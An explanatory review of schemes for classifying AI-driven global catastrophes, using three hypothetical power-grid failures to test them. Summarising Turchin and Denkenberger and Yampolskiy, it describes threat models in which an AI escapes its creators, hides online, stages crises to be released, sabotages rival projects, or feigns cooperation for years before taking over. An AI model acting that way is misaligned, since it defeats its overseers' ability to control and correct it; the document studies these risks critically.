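# Classifying the ways AI could cause global catastrophe, including the loss of electricity and industry

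## What counts as a global catastrophe and what a classification does

A global catastrophe is an event or process that damages human welfare across the world. The usual examples are nuclear war, pandemics, asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and severe climate change, and researchers now include artificial intelligence. The field that studies these dangers together is young. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, counted about 10 publications from 2010 and more than 150 from 2023, and found that definitions of the central terms vary.

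AI fits awkwardly among the other entries because it could contribute to a disaster in several ways, whereas an asteroid does harm by striking the Earth. Someone could use AI as a weapon, it could make a mistake in a place where mistakes spread, or a whole economy could come to depend on it. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study that the research organisation RAND ran for the US Department of Homeland Security, concluded that AI could also worsen the danger of nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. This variety has led to many classifications, which are schemes that sort possible AI disasters into categories. What a scheme includes depends on how bad an outcome has to be before it counts, and on what its makers want to use it for.

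### Where authors draw the line

The best-known numerical threshold for a global catastrophe is roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. It comes from a 2008 book on global catastrophic risks edited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, as Baum (2009) reported in a review of the book. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023), a guide to methods that AI developers could borrow from aviation, finance and nuclear power, uses a similar threshold of several million deaths, or severe disruption of the social and political order worldwide.

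Ten million deaths is roughly one person in 800. Willis and colleagues point out that the influenza pandemic of 1918–1920 and several wars and famines crossed that threshold. Cancer kills about 10 million people every year and cardiovascular disease more than 20 million, yet the definition does not seem to cover either. They infer that it tacitly requires a catastrophe to be new and sudden, which excludes harm that builds up slowly. Counting deaths and dollars also misses damage to government or to the quality of life. They therefore use the threshold alongside other measures and include slow harm. Their example is AI, which could bring civilisation down by gradually spreading into critical infrastructure.

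*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) sets a much higher threshold, defining a global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of the world's population, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, within years or decades. At today's population that is about two billion people, some two hundred times the figure in the 2008 book. A loss of 10% is a lesser grade, "global decimation". Kemp and colleagues chose 10% because a loss of that size has historical precedent and 25% because one that large does not, but they concede that both numbers are partly arbitrary.

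Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, use an even stricter definition. They count only human extinction or the end of civilisation, and exclude unemployment in itself, accidents with self-driving cars and drastic damage to humanity's future that stops short of those two outcomes. They still identify several dozen scenarios. They include unemployment as a possible route to such an outcome, because they think machines could displace people as one species crowds out another.

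A disaster that killed 12 million people, and from which the world recovered, would meet the definitions of a global catastrophe used by Bostrom and Ćirković and by Koessler and Schuett. It would fall well short of those used by Kemp and colleagues and by Turchin and Denkenberger. Two people who give very different odds of a global catastrophe from AI may therefore expect the same events and differ only in how they define the term.

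### Existential catastrophe and the collapse of civilisation

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) defines an existential risk as one that could bring intelligent life from Earth to a premature end, or could ruin its potential for a good future so badly that it never recovers. The paper derives this definition from a grid that classifies risks by scope and severity. Scope runs from a single person through a region and the whole world to nearly all future generations. Severity runs from barely noticeable through endurable to crushing, which covers death and any permanent, drastic loss of quality of life. Existential risks are those whose harm is crushing and reaches nearly everyone who would ever live.

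Extinction has to be "premature" to count because, as Greaves observes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will die out at some point whatever happens, if only because the universe will eventually run down. Extinction is also hard to bring about. *Extinction of the human species* argues that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across all the environments where people live, leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce, and overcome people's ability to learn about the threat and respond. Even a very long power failure would not obviously do any of these things.

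The loss of electricity and industry is more directly relevant to the other half of Bostrom's definition. Besides extinction, he lists three classes of existential risk: permanent stagnation, a future that reaches technological maturity in a hopelessly flawed form, and later ruin after a good start. Permanent stagnation includes "unrecovered collapse", in which humanity loses much of its present economic and technological capability and never regains it. Bostrom thinks one might expect people to rebuild even after a complete collapse, so anyone who classifies a blackout as permanent stagnation needs to explain why recovery would fail.

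Not everyone accepts this broad definition. US law limits existential risk to extinction. Kemp and colleagues argue that nobody can judge a loss of "potential" without first settling what humanity should value in the long run, and they consider the definition too ambiguous for scientific inquiry. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, instead ask whether a risk from AI is comparable to extinction in moral significance, which leaves the same question of values open. The objection is somewhat weaker for a study of power grids, because researchers can track deaths, hunger and the state of industry without a theory of human potential.

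Collapse of civilisation is a third idea, which authors often conflate with the other two. Willis and colleagues define it as a fairly rapid breakdown of social and political order that costs a society its stability, usually with mass death, economic decline and the disintegration of government. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* defines it as a steep decline in a society's capacity to provide essentials such as food, housing and security. This second definition is easier to check against facts, because it requires a quantity that falls and a threshold below which basic functions stop. For example, an observer can measure how much food still reaches a city, but deciding whether a government has disintegrated takes more judgement.

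A collapse can be a global catastrophe in its own right and also a step towards extinction. Willis and colleagues note that survivors might no longer be able to deflect an asteroid, or might still hold nuclear material and pathogens without the institutions that kept both safe. Little is known about how well a civilisation recovers, so nobody could be certain during a collapse which kind of catastrophe it was.

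### Hazard, event and consequence

A hazard is a source of possible harm, an event is the thing that goes wrong, and a consequence is the harm that follows. In an example from Kemp and colleagues, a cyclone destroys a region's electrical infrastructure, and a deadly heat wave then arrives while people have no power. The cyclone is the hazard, the loss of power is the event, and the deaths are the consequence. The heat wave is another hazard, which the outage made more lethal. In a mild autumn, the same outage would kill far fewer people. The toll also depends on how many people live in the area, how well they cope without cooling and how fast repair crews work, so Kemp and colleagues divide risk into hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response.

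The distinction between hazard and event affects what people can do. Willis and colleagues separate measures that prevent a hazard from measures that reduce the consequences of the event. For AI, they list several preventive measures, including a pause in development, human oversight of decisions in high-risk fields, and the ability to roll back a system that misbehaves. Under response and recovery they enter "not applicable", because they consider the pathways and outcomes too uncertain. Someone who starts from the event can still plan a response, since a region without power needs water, food, fuel and spare parts whether a storm, a saboteur or software cut off the supply. "Not applicable" is therefore too pessimistic, though it is understandable for someone who starts from the hazard and asks what an unknown future AI might do.

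For a long time, research on global catastrophes started from the hazard. According to Jehn and colleagues, early work assessed nuclear war, dangerous AI and other large threats one by one. Later critics found this too simple and wanted research to account for exposure, vulnerability and response as well.

### What a classification consists of

A classification sorts things by asking one or more questions of each, such as who acts or which system breaks. Each question is a dimension, and its possible answers are the categories. Koessler and Schuett distinguish typologies, which rest on abstract concepts, from taxonomies, which rest on data. Biological laboratories use a taxonomy that sorts viruses by genome, structure and method of replication. Aviation has a typology of human mistakes that separates latent conditions in the organisation from unsafe acts by individuals, and divides unsafe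 acts into errors and violations. There is no data yet from AI catastrophes, so Koessler and Schuett recommend typologies for the catastrophes and taxonomies for their causes, some of which researchers can already observe. In practice, many schemes mix the two, and people call the result a taxonomy.

Risk managers usually want categories that cover everything without overlapping, but overlap is hard to avoid because accidents have several causes at once. Turchin and Denkenberger acknowledge that most accidents combine weak regulation, short-sighted management, programming errors and operator failures, but they hold that one main contributor usually stands out and that prevention should concentrate there. Their own example shows that the main contributor can be hard to identify. They first cite the crash of a self-driving Uber car as a case of a safety driver not watching the road, and a little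 later as a case of software that needed to get better at recognising pedestrians. Both descriptions are fair, but they suggest different remedies.

Full coverage is just as hard to achieve. Koessler and Schuett think it is rarely possible, and they advise companies to keep at least two complementary typologies of catastrophic risk and to revise them every three or six months. Turchin and Denkenberger expect that their list is missing some of the most serious scenarios. They also left out a few on purpose to avoid giving terrorists ideas, so readers cannot see all the gaps in the list.

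### Three uses

A classification can help researchers find overlooked risks. They cross two or more of its dimensions and look for combinations that nobody has discussed. Koessler and Schuett do this with a scheme by Shahar Avin and co-authors, which sorts catastrophes by the critical system they hit, how they spread around the world and why prevention fails. AI appears in that scheme only as a weapon. By combining other entries, Koessler and Schuett identify a different danger, in which food chains come to rely completely on AI because people trust machines more than one another, and then break down. Turchin and Denkenberger say their own grid helped them find similar risks, including bioterrorists using AI that is capable in only one narrow field.

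An unfilled combination in the grid is only a prompt for thought. Some combinations are empty because everyone overlooked them and others because they are impossible, and the grid does not show which are which. Turchin and Denkenberger leave estimating the probabilities to later work.

Classifications also help to assign responsibility. Turchin and Denkenberger sort disasters by agency, meaning whose action or failure causes them, because this shows whether to aim prevention at scientists, states, society as a whole or the AI itself. A regulator can deal with a single company whose owners gamble with safety for profit. But if several companies or states are racing each other, restraining one will not stop the rest, and only rules that bind all of them have much chance of working. A classification that allows only one culprit per disaster will therefore handle such a race badly.

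How people classify catastrophes also affects which risks they prioritise. Bostrom rates the seriousness of a risk by scope, severity and probability, and argues that people who act for humanity as a whole should put existential risks first. Applying his ranking depends on which harms the user counts. Someone who counts only the end of civilisation has no reason to work on preventing a blackout that kills five million people, unless it might lead to something worse. Any such ranking for AI is weakest on probability. Willis and colleagues call the likelihood of an AI catastrophe deeply uncertain and found little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling to base an estimate on. Planners can use a classification to decide which kinds of harm to compare, but they need another source for the probabilities.

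These purposes call for different classifications. A prosecutor or regulator needs to know who acted, while an emergency planner would rather sort disasters by what stops working and for how long. The planner may not care who was at fault until power is restored.

### AI in late 2026 and three test cases

By late 2026 the leading AI systems work as agents, pursuing goals through long chains of steps on a computer, alone or in large teams. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the companies that develop them. More than a billion people use AI, but methods for aligning it with its makers' intentions and monitoring it remain imperfect. When Turchin and Denkenberger wrote, malicious software that could compose convincing emails and adapt itself to many kinds of machine was still a prediction. AI's skill with software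 now helps both attackers and defenders of computer networks, and systems that can carry out tasks unaided are easier to put in charge of equipment. These abilities don't show that an AI could black out a region by itself, which would also take access to the machinery and knowledge of how that particular grid runs.

Turchin and Denkenberger warn that power generation, transport and food production could once run without computers but are coming to depend on them entirely, and that a large enough failure could end in famine and the collapse of technological civilisation. They also doubt that malicious software confined to one kind of target would cause an extinction-level disaster. The three hypothetical cases that follow all begin below that level. Whether any of them becomes a global catastrophe, by whichever definition, depends on how far the failure spreads and how long it lasts.

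In case A, a state or criminal group sets out to cut off a region's electricity. It uses an AI system to search electricity companies' networks for weaknesses, write malware and plan the timing of the attack. The AI does what the attackers ask. The power fails across the region, and the attackers may try to keep it off.

Nobody intends harm in case B. A grid operator uses an AI system to help balance supply and demand, and the system misreads the situation and recommends or carries out the wrong action. The staff on duty trust the system or notice the error too late. The fault then spreads to neighbouring parts of the grid that had been working normally.

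Case C starts outside the grid. Factories, hauliers, banks and power companies all rely on a few AI services for their daily business, and those services fail at the same time, perhaps because they share a flaw or a data centre. The firms cannot go back to their old methods because they have retired the old software and the people who knew those methods have left. Production and deliveries stop in many places at once, although each firm had sensible reasons for buying the service.

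## Classification by the AI's power and by who acts

Cases A, B and C differ in who is at fault, and each would also look different if the AI were far more capable than today's. Turchin and Denkenberger built their classification on these two dimensions, power and agency, in a paper published in *AI & Society* in May 2018. They thought public debate had focused on two extremes, lost jobs and a superintelligence that wipes out humanity in pursuit of some arbitrary goal. They also wanted to recover "orphaned" risks, their term for risks that earlier writers had described and later ones had dropped, sometimes because of fashion and sometimes because of quarrels between groups of researchers.

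### The scale of power

The scale has three main stages. Narrow AI cannot improve itself and works in a limited field, where it may far outperform any person. Turchin and Denkenberger include both the systems of their day, which played games and drove cars, and "robotic brains" with some command of language, which they expected to appear soon in military drones and home robots.

They add a stage called young AI to the usual account. A young AI is more capable than most humans but not yet superintelligent, and it has begun to improve itself. They divide this stage into steps, some of which an AI might skip. The AI starts as a "seed" that its creators probably help to improve. It then turns against them, stays confined to their computers for a time, escapes onto the internet and hides there until it is strong enough to take over.

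Mature AI controls the world. Its first form is a "singleton", Bostrom's term for a single power with no rival, and a later form spreads through the galaxy.

This order follows a scenario described by Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which AI grows steadily more powerful until one system can improve itself and then far surpasses all others. Turchin and Denkenberger use this scenario as a baseline and discuss departures from it. In one, many AIs develop side by side over several years, and some merge with existing states.

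Turchin and Denkenberger chose power as a dimension because it correlates with time. A danger that needs only narrow AI could arrive soon, while one that needs a mature AI leaves longer to prepare. Power also affects which defences can work. Methods for controlling a superintelligence would probably do little about narrow AI, which depends mainly on the people who run it. For example, making an AI follow its owner's wishes doesn't help if the owner wants to write a virus. They judge that the danger will peak between the first self-improving AI and the moment when one AI, or a group of them, gains global power.

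### Who acts

The second dimension extends a scheme by the philosopher Torres, who divided the causes of catastrophe into "errors" and "terrors". Errors are mistakes by programmers and operators, while terrors are the work of people who mean harm, such as hackers, states that build AI weapons and members of doomsday cults.

Turchin and Denkenberger add people who knowingly accept a small chance of disaster for personal gain. A scientist might run a dangerous experiment for fame, or the owners of an AI company might put profit ahead of safety. They put quotation marks around "rational" when describing such people, because each one ignores how many others are taking the same risk. If a thousand people each ran an independent one-in-a-thousand risk of causing the same catastrophe, the chance that at least one would cause it is about 63%. Turchin and Denkenberger also add the interaction of many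 agents, as in an arms race, where every side acts sensibly and the result is bad for all.

An AI can become an agent too, once it has a model of itself and its own goals. Its goals may have nothing to do with human values, as with the "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary machine that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. It may also misread human values. For example, an AI told to make people happy and to judge its success by counting smiles might cover the universe with smiley faces. Or it may faithfully serve people who want to do harm.

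Finally, a catastrophe may involve no agent. A system that only answers questions can give advice that looks good but turns out to be disastrous. A catastrophe from another source, such as an engineered pandemic, may also happen because nobody has built an AI that could prevent it.

Turchin and Denkenberger match each kind of agency to a social group that others should watch. When an AI competently pursues the wrong goal, they blame AI safety researchers, or a developer that did too little safety research. This seems harsh on the researchers, who rarely make the final decision on whether a company builds or releases a system.

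The full grid has eight levels of power and ten kinds of agency, and Turchin and Denkenberger fill 26 of its 80 cells. It divides the risks more finely than Yampolskiy's earlier *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), which classifies dangers by their timing and source. The simplified version below counts an AI that serves malicious people under human malice, and an AI with the wrong goals under the AI itself.

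| Who or what acts | Narrow AI | Young AI | Mature AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human error | An accident in critical infrastructure; a wrong command to a robotic army | – | – |
| Human malice | Swarms of killer drones; AI used in dangerous biotechnology | A doomsday weapon used to blackmail the world | An AI built to do evil |
| Knowing risk-taking | Early adoption of untested AI | – | – |
| The AI itself | Ransomware that improves itself | An AI that causes a catastrophe in order to escape | A paperclip maximiser; an AI that halts |
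| Many interacting agents | Mass unemployment; an economy that no longer needs people | Robots that replace humans | A cold war between two AIs |
| No agent | An extremely addictive drug; other catastrophes that no AI prevents | Simulations without consciousness that replace humans | An AI that ignores humanity |

Every example of human error and of knowing risk-taking is in the column for narrow AI. Turchin and Denkenberger apparently assume that once an AI is strong enough, its own conduct matters more than its operators' mistakes. But people can give a wrong instruction to a powerful system as easily as to a weak one, and the results could be worse. The matching cells for more powerful AI are probably empty mainly because the scale is based on a scenario in which a powerful AI soon stops taking orders.

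### Viruses with narrow AI

Turchin and Denkenberger thought researchers had neglected malicious software that is cleverer than an ordinary virus but far short of general intelligence. Such a program could model its surroundings and adapt its behaviour to them. The danger depends on how many machines it reaches and how much harm each can do. A virus that attacked household robots would have to spread around the world to cause a global catastrophe, whereas one that attacked the control systems of nuclear weapons might need to reach only a few.

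A state could write such a virus to damage an enemy's infrastructure, and the virus could accidentally spread much further. The paper's model for a state weapon is Stuxnet, malware that sabotaged uranium centrifuges in Iran and was discovered in 2010. Criminals could produce another kind, ransomware that uses the money it extorts to pay people to spread it and write new features. This program could improve without being intelligent, because people would write the improvements.

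The worst case in the paper is a "multi-pandemic", in which many computer viruses appear at about the same time, or one virus can attack almost every computerised system. If the viruses arrive gradually, antivirus companies can adapt and operators can switch off the most vulnerable equipment. A surprise attack would leave no time for either. Switching equipment off is also risky, since nuclear plants, stores of spent fuel and dams become dangerous when nobody maintains them.

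### The dangers of young AI

A young AI could be more violent than a superintelligence because it is weaker and in more of a hurry, since its owners might turn it off and a rival AI might appear at any time. According to Turchin and Denkenberger, an AI that could build its own nanomachines could probably take over the world without killing anyone. A young AI would have to use cruder methods, such as provoking a nuclear war, making a simple bioweapon or releasing a virus into other machines. It might also stage a crisis while still confined, so that its operators would release it to help. People hunting for an escaped AI might also do great damage, for example by cutting off electricity worldwide.

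At this stage the AI's ultimate goals would hardly affect its behaviour, because a benevolent AI and a paperclip maximiser would both need to survive and gather resources first. Turchin and Denkenberger allow that a benevolent AI might choose a gentler route, but only if this did not endanger its eventual success.

Their own work gives a strong reason to doubt that this violent stage would occur. They argue that an AI which cooperates with its owners has an advantage, because it uses no resources on hiding or fighting. Such an AI could avoid the weak and desperate phase entirely by cooperating until it was a full superintelligence with a large infrastructure, and only then turning on its owners.

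The argument also assumes that the AI has very ambitious goals. In a companion chapter, *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger derive the conflict from goals that have no limits in space or time, or that at least cover the whole surface of the Earth. An AI with such goals has to deal with states, its creators and other AIs. They add that an AI with no aim of dominating the world would probably have little effect on world events. That may be true of deliberate takeovers, but it isn't true of accidents, since the system in case B blacks out part of a grid without having any goals.

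### AI that halts

If a mature AI that runs the world's infrastructure stops working, everything it controls stops too, including any defences it provided against other AIs. Some of its robots might instead keep operating without supervision, and unsupervised military drones could start a war.

Turchin and Denkenberger list possible causes at several levels. The decay of a single radioactive atom could flip a bit in an important part of the system, such as the description of its goals. An AI that rewrites its own code might introduce a new bug each time. It may also have to shut down the old version before starting the new one, losing control of its surroundings in between. Testing becomes harder as the system grows, because the number of its possible internal states multiplies.

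An AI might also stop because it has finished its task, or because it can give itself its reward directly, without acting on the outside world. Eurisko, an AI program from around 1980 that could modify its own rules, had a small version of this problem when one rule corrupted its internal measure of usefulness. The most speculative causes in the paper are "philosophical landmines". For example, an AI might reason that no fact about the world can justify a goal, conclude that its own goals are arbitrary, and stop pursuing them.

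Turchin and Denkenberger connect all this to the halting problem. The mathematician Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will stop. They take this to mean that nobody can predict whether or when a given AI will halt. That goes too far, because engineers can still prove that particular programs will keep running. They can also install a backup that takes over when the main system fails.

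Turchin and Denkenberger write that a superhuman AI might design a "safe mode" for recovering from most bugs, and that a decentralised system built like the internet would withstand faults better, though its parts might come into conflict. They consider a late halt improbable but think it would do more damage the more advanced the AI had become. However, they attribute the damage to how much the AI controls, and people can hand control of essential services to a system that is not especially intelligent.

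### The seven-day estimate

A young AI would have more time to hide and grow if its rivals were far behind. To estimate the gap, Turchin and Denkenberger assumed that about 100 teams were trying to build general AI and that all of them would succeed within two years of one another, at evenly spaced dates. This gives a gap of about seven days between one team and the next.

Each new version of a self-improving AI needs testing, so they doubted that a week would be long enough for the first AI to gain a decisive lead. They expected several AIs to take off at nearly the same time, with chaotic results. The first AI would also have a strong motive to sabotage the other projects at once, perhaps by staging a catastrophe.

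The estimated gap between teams depends heavily on the inputs. In their companion chapter, Turchin and Denkenberger imagine 1,000 teams finishing within a year and get a gap of about eight hours, though they note that most of the world's AI teams are not working on general AI. In their classification paper, they count only about ten "main players". Ten evenly spaced teams would finish 73 days apart.

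Replacing even spacing with random dates changes the result little. If the 100 finishing dates fell at random over the two years, with every day equally likely, the average gap between the first and second teams would still be about seven days. The median would be five days, and the chance of a gap longer than a month would be about 1.5%.

The shape of the distribution matters much more. Even spacing implies that the front of the race is as crowded as the middle, but many races have a few leaders and a large pack behind them. If the dates followed a bell curve with the same average of two years between first and last, the first two teams would finish about seven weeks apart on average.

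Epoch AI, a research institute, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one index of capability, which allows a rough comparison with real models. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from March 2023. The 17 models that led after it, up to June 2026, stayed at the top for a median of about seven weeks, and none for longer than 98 days.

These figures only approximate the gap between rivals. A model loses its lead as soon as a better one appears, even if the same company made both, as happened when OpenAI's o1 overtook the company's earlier o1-mini after 96 days. Epoch AI counts any increase in the score, however small, as a change of leader, and some increases fall within the margin of error. The dates are also those of public releases, and the leading companies have stronger models they have not released.

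In late November, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter, scored Anthropic and OpenAI level on their best models and described the frontier as a race between the two. The gaps are longer further back. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. It also found that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated that two of them were 93 and 177 days behind at the beginning of December.

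Developers are thus clustered, and a gap of a week between projects may be about right for the leaders but far too short for most of the others. This makes it less plausible that a hundred projects would all succeed in quick succession. If only two or three companies are near the lead, a government has fewer projects to watch, but whichever company pulls ahead of the group may have months before the next challengers catch up.

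The developers' finishing dates also affect one another. According to the companion chapter, a team might launch an unfinished AI if it learned that a rival had started, which would shorten the gap. The chapter's historical examples of close finishes are the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed at the patent office within hours of each other in 1876, and the race to bring back a sample from the Moon, in which the Soviet probe Luna 15 crashed at the time of the Apollo 11 landing. These examples do not show that close finishes are common, because people remember them for being close.

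Delays can also narrow the gaps between developers. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood among leading developers in August 2026 to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and nobody may overtake. The developers had no formal agreement to slow down at the time. A shared pause would keep the leaders close together, but only those who observed it.

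The outcome after the first two AIs arrive depends on whether the first one's lead over the second grows. Bostrom expects it to grow, because each improvement should make the next one easier. Yampolskiy argues that progress in intelligence may slow, in which case the second AI would catch up. Even accurate estimates of when the two AIs will arrive would not show whether Bostrom or Yampolskiy is right.

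### Placing the three cases

Case A belongs under human malice. It closely resembles the attacks on infrastructure that Turchin and Denkenberger describe in their discussion of narrow AI, and their advice about whom to watch applies directly, since the attackers are a state or a criminal group. The AI's level of power is harder to assign, because it does several different jobs for the attackers and so is hardly narrow. The full grid puts a more general AI that serves malicious people under a different heading, where the example for young AI is a doomsday weapon, but the people to stop are the same under either heading.

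Case B's obvious place in the grid of risks is under human error, where the first example is an accident in critical infrastructure, but two other cells fit about as well. The system misread the state of the power network, which is an AI error, and the company may have installed it before anyone had tested it properly, which is knowing risk-taking. Better staff training, better software and stricter rules on adoption would each address one of these causes. However, the grid of risks doesn't cover the spread of the fault, which is what makes case B serious. The same mistake on a small, isolated network would be a local nuisance.

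Case C is the hardest to place because it combines the agency of one cell with the mechanism of another. Many firms made sensible choices that add up to a dangerous result, so by agency it belongs under many interacting agents. But the narrow AI examples in that row are mass unemployment and an economy that gradually stops needing people, and neither involves a sudden stop. The sudden stop appears under mature AI, where a singleton halts and everything else stops too.

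Turchin and Denkenberger place a catastrophic halt at the superintelligent end of their scale, but dependence can come much earlier. When discussing narrow AI, they warn about industries that cannot run without computers, yet they don't give this risk its own cell in their classification. How much an AI can do and how much people rely on it are separate quantities. A company can come to rely on a mediocre system by dismissing the people who used to do the work.

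A government order can cause a halt without superintelligence or even a technical fault. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, announced that the company could comply only by abruptly disabling both models for all customers. Anthropic believed the government was concerned about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards.

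*Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reported on 1 July that access was back, so the interruption lasted a little under three weeks. Customers could switch to Anthropic's other models, which remained available throughout. The firms in case C have no alternative, and their services all fail at once. The June order is also hard to classify by who acted, because it was a deliberate act by a government that cited national security, and the classification grid has no category for a precautionary halt.

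### General models and the dates of 2017

The scale of power fits the AI of 2026 only loosely. Current models are plainly not narrow. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of one of its 2026 models, reports that the model scored 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, and got full marks on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. Turchin and Denkenberger expected narrow AI to be skilled at finding weaknesses in software, but that skill has appeared in a system that also does mathematics and office work.

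OpenAI reports that the same model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of everyday computer use, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. This lower score makes it difficult to assign the model a single level of power. A planner worried about malware would place it high, while one asking whether it could run an office unaided might place it lower. The score does not prove that the model is worse than people at operating a computer, because scores on different tests do not share a scale.

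Today's AI is not clearly a young AI either. The coding that models do for their developers resembles the "seed" step, in which people help an AI to improve itself. But in the later steps, a young AI is either confined by its creators or hiding from them. Today's models are commercial products, and the scale has no step for an AI that is highly capable, widely sold and still under its owner's control. For example, Anthropic was able to switch off two of its most capable models for every customer in June.

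Turchin and Denkenberger did consider human-level AI that does not improve itself, citing the researcher Paul Christiano's idea of "prosaic AI", built mainly from neural networks that already existed. They thought such a system could still be dangerous as a weapon or part of a repressive state. They also allowed that an AI might give its owner a decisive strategic advantage without improving itself, for example by strengthening the secret service of a nuclear superpower. These passages fit 2026 better than the grid does, because they do not require ability, self-improvement and independence from humans to rise together.

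Some of the dates in the paper have already passed. Turchin and Denkenberger took most of them from a 2017 survey by Grace and colleagues, in which AI researchers typically expected AI to outperform humans at all tasks in about 45 years. They read the survey as showing that about one researcher in ten expected human-level AI as early as 2023. They thought "robotic brains" might appear from 2024 and dated the singleton to 2100.

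These dates reflect what researchers believed before modern language models, so they are no longer a sound basis for judging how much time remains to prepare. The abilities relevant to case A already exist, regardless of when the first self-improving AI appears. For case C, the time available depends on how quickly firms retire their old systems, which no one can infer from a forecast of AI's intelligence.

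## Classification by cause: misuse, accident, competition and uncontrolled AI

The firms in case C all made sensible decisions, but together they created a danger that nobody chose. Knowing who acted does not explain how that happened, so many researchers classify AI disasters by cause instead. Four causes recur in their schemes: someone wants the harm, someone makes a mistake, competition pushes people to take risks, or an AI pursues aims nobody meant it to have. Researchers disagree about where to draw the lines between these causes, which affects whom they expect to prevent the harm.

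### How a system becomes dangerous

*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, by the computer scientist Yampolskiy, classifies AI systems by how and when they became dangerous. The cause can be people's deliberate acts, their mistakes, the system's surroundings, or changes the system makes to itself. The first three are external causes and the last is internal. Each can operate before or after the system is deployed (put into use), which gives eight pathways.

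| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate act | A programmer sabotages the software | Hackers reverse a medical system's goal, so that it tries to cause cancer |
| Mistake | Designers give the system goals that conflict with human values | The system misunderstands a spoken command |
| Surroundings | Scientists run an AI extracted from an alien radio signal | A cosmic ray flips one bit in the memory |
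| The system itself | A self-improving AI develops its own goals | An AI behaves well for years while it waits to take over |

Yampolskiy considers malicious design the hardest danger to defend against, because someone who wants a harmful AI can build in every other kind of flaw too. Most AI safety research at the time dealt with poor design. Sceptics cannot dismiss the danger from a system built to do harm by arguing, as they could about the side effects of poor design, that it might never appear in the finished system.

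Yampolskiy's eight pathways work less well when there is no single designer. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) objects that Yampolskiy assumes a system's creators share one intention. If several systems with different purposes interact, there may be no such intention.

### Competition and harm without a culprit

By 2019 it was common to divide AI risks into misuse, in which people use a system unethically, and accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm. Someone who looks only at that step will think of ethical guidelines, bans on dangerous tools and punishment for culprits. The chain of causes is often much longer, and its earlier steps offer other chances to intervene. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore added a third category, structure,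 for the incentives and surroundings that shape people's decisions.

They illustrate it with the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, interlocking railway timetables forced European governments to mobilise either quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to start the war and widen it. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered, but a technology could clearly contribute to a disaster in this way without any accident or misuse.

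AI can change the circumstances in which people make decisions. If it helped states find one another's hidden missiles, even a government with only defensive aims might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis. Existing circumstances also shape how people use AI. For example, an army may give its weapons more autonomy because it expects its adversaries to do the same.

To recognise a structural risk, Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask whether the risk would fall much if one person or organisation behaved differently. Stopping the attackers would prevent the blackout in case A, and a more careful engineer might prevent the one in case B. In case C, a haulier that kept its old software would protect itself but hardly reduce the danger to everyone else.

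The older division into two is still common in public debate. In July 2026 a United Nations scientific panel published a preliminary report on AI, which arranges its findings by subject rather than cause. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quoted the panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as saying that science could not rule out catastrophic harm from AI, "either on its own or due to malicious users", a division that does not cover Case C.

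*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists four sources of catastrophe: malicious use, competition, organisational risks and rogue AIs. It uses "catastrophe" to mean devastating consequences for vast numbers of people. Competition takes the form of an "AI race", in which companies and armies deploy unsafe systems or hand over control to them because they fear falling behind, although this is in no one's interest.

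Hendrycks and colleagues describe their four causes as intentional, structural, accidental and internal. These correspond closely to Yampolskiy's four. The one large difference is that Yampolskiy's examples of dangerous surroundings were cosmic rays and alien signals, while theirs are rival companies and armies. Governments can regulate an industry, so Hendrycks and colleagues recommend safety regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI.

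Critch and Russell classify harm to whole societies by who is accountable for it, without giving a minimum number of deaths. They borrow a method from safety engineering, the fault tree, in which the branches at each point cover every possibility. Their tree consists of five questions about the people who created the AI:

1. Is there a unified group, such as a company or an army, that is primarily accountable for the technology? If not, the harm comes from diffusion of responsibility.
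2. Did the creators expect it to have a major effect on society? If not, the harm is "bigger than expected", as with a leak from a laboratory.
3. Did they expect a substantial risk to society? If not, it is "worse than expected", as with a popular product that creates problems and only partly solves them.
4. Did they intend harm? If not, the type is wilful indifference, as when a company accepts pollution or misinformation as a side effect of making money.
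5. Were they acting for a state? The answer separates state weaponisation from criminal weaponisation.

Each question has only two answers, so every case fits somewhere in the classification. Critch and Russell concede that this alone does not make a classification useful, since sorting disasters by whether the day of the month was a prime number would also cover every case.

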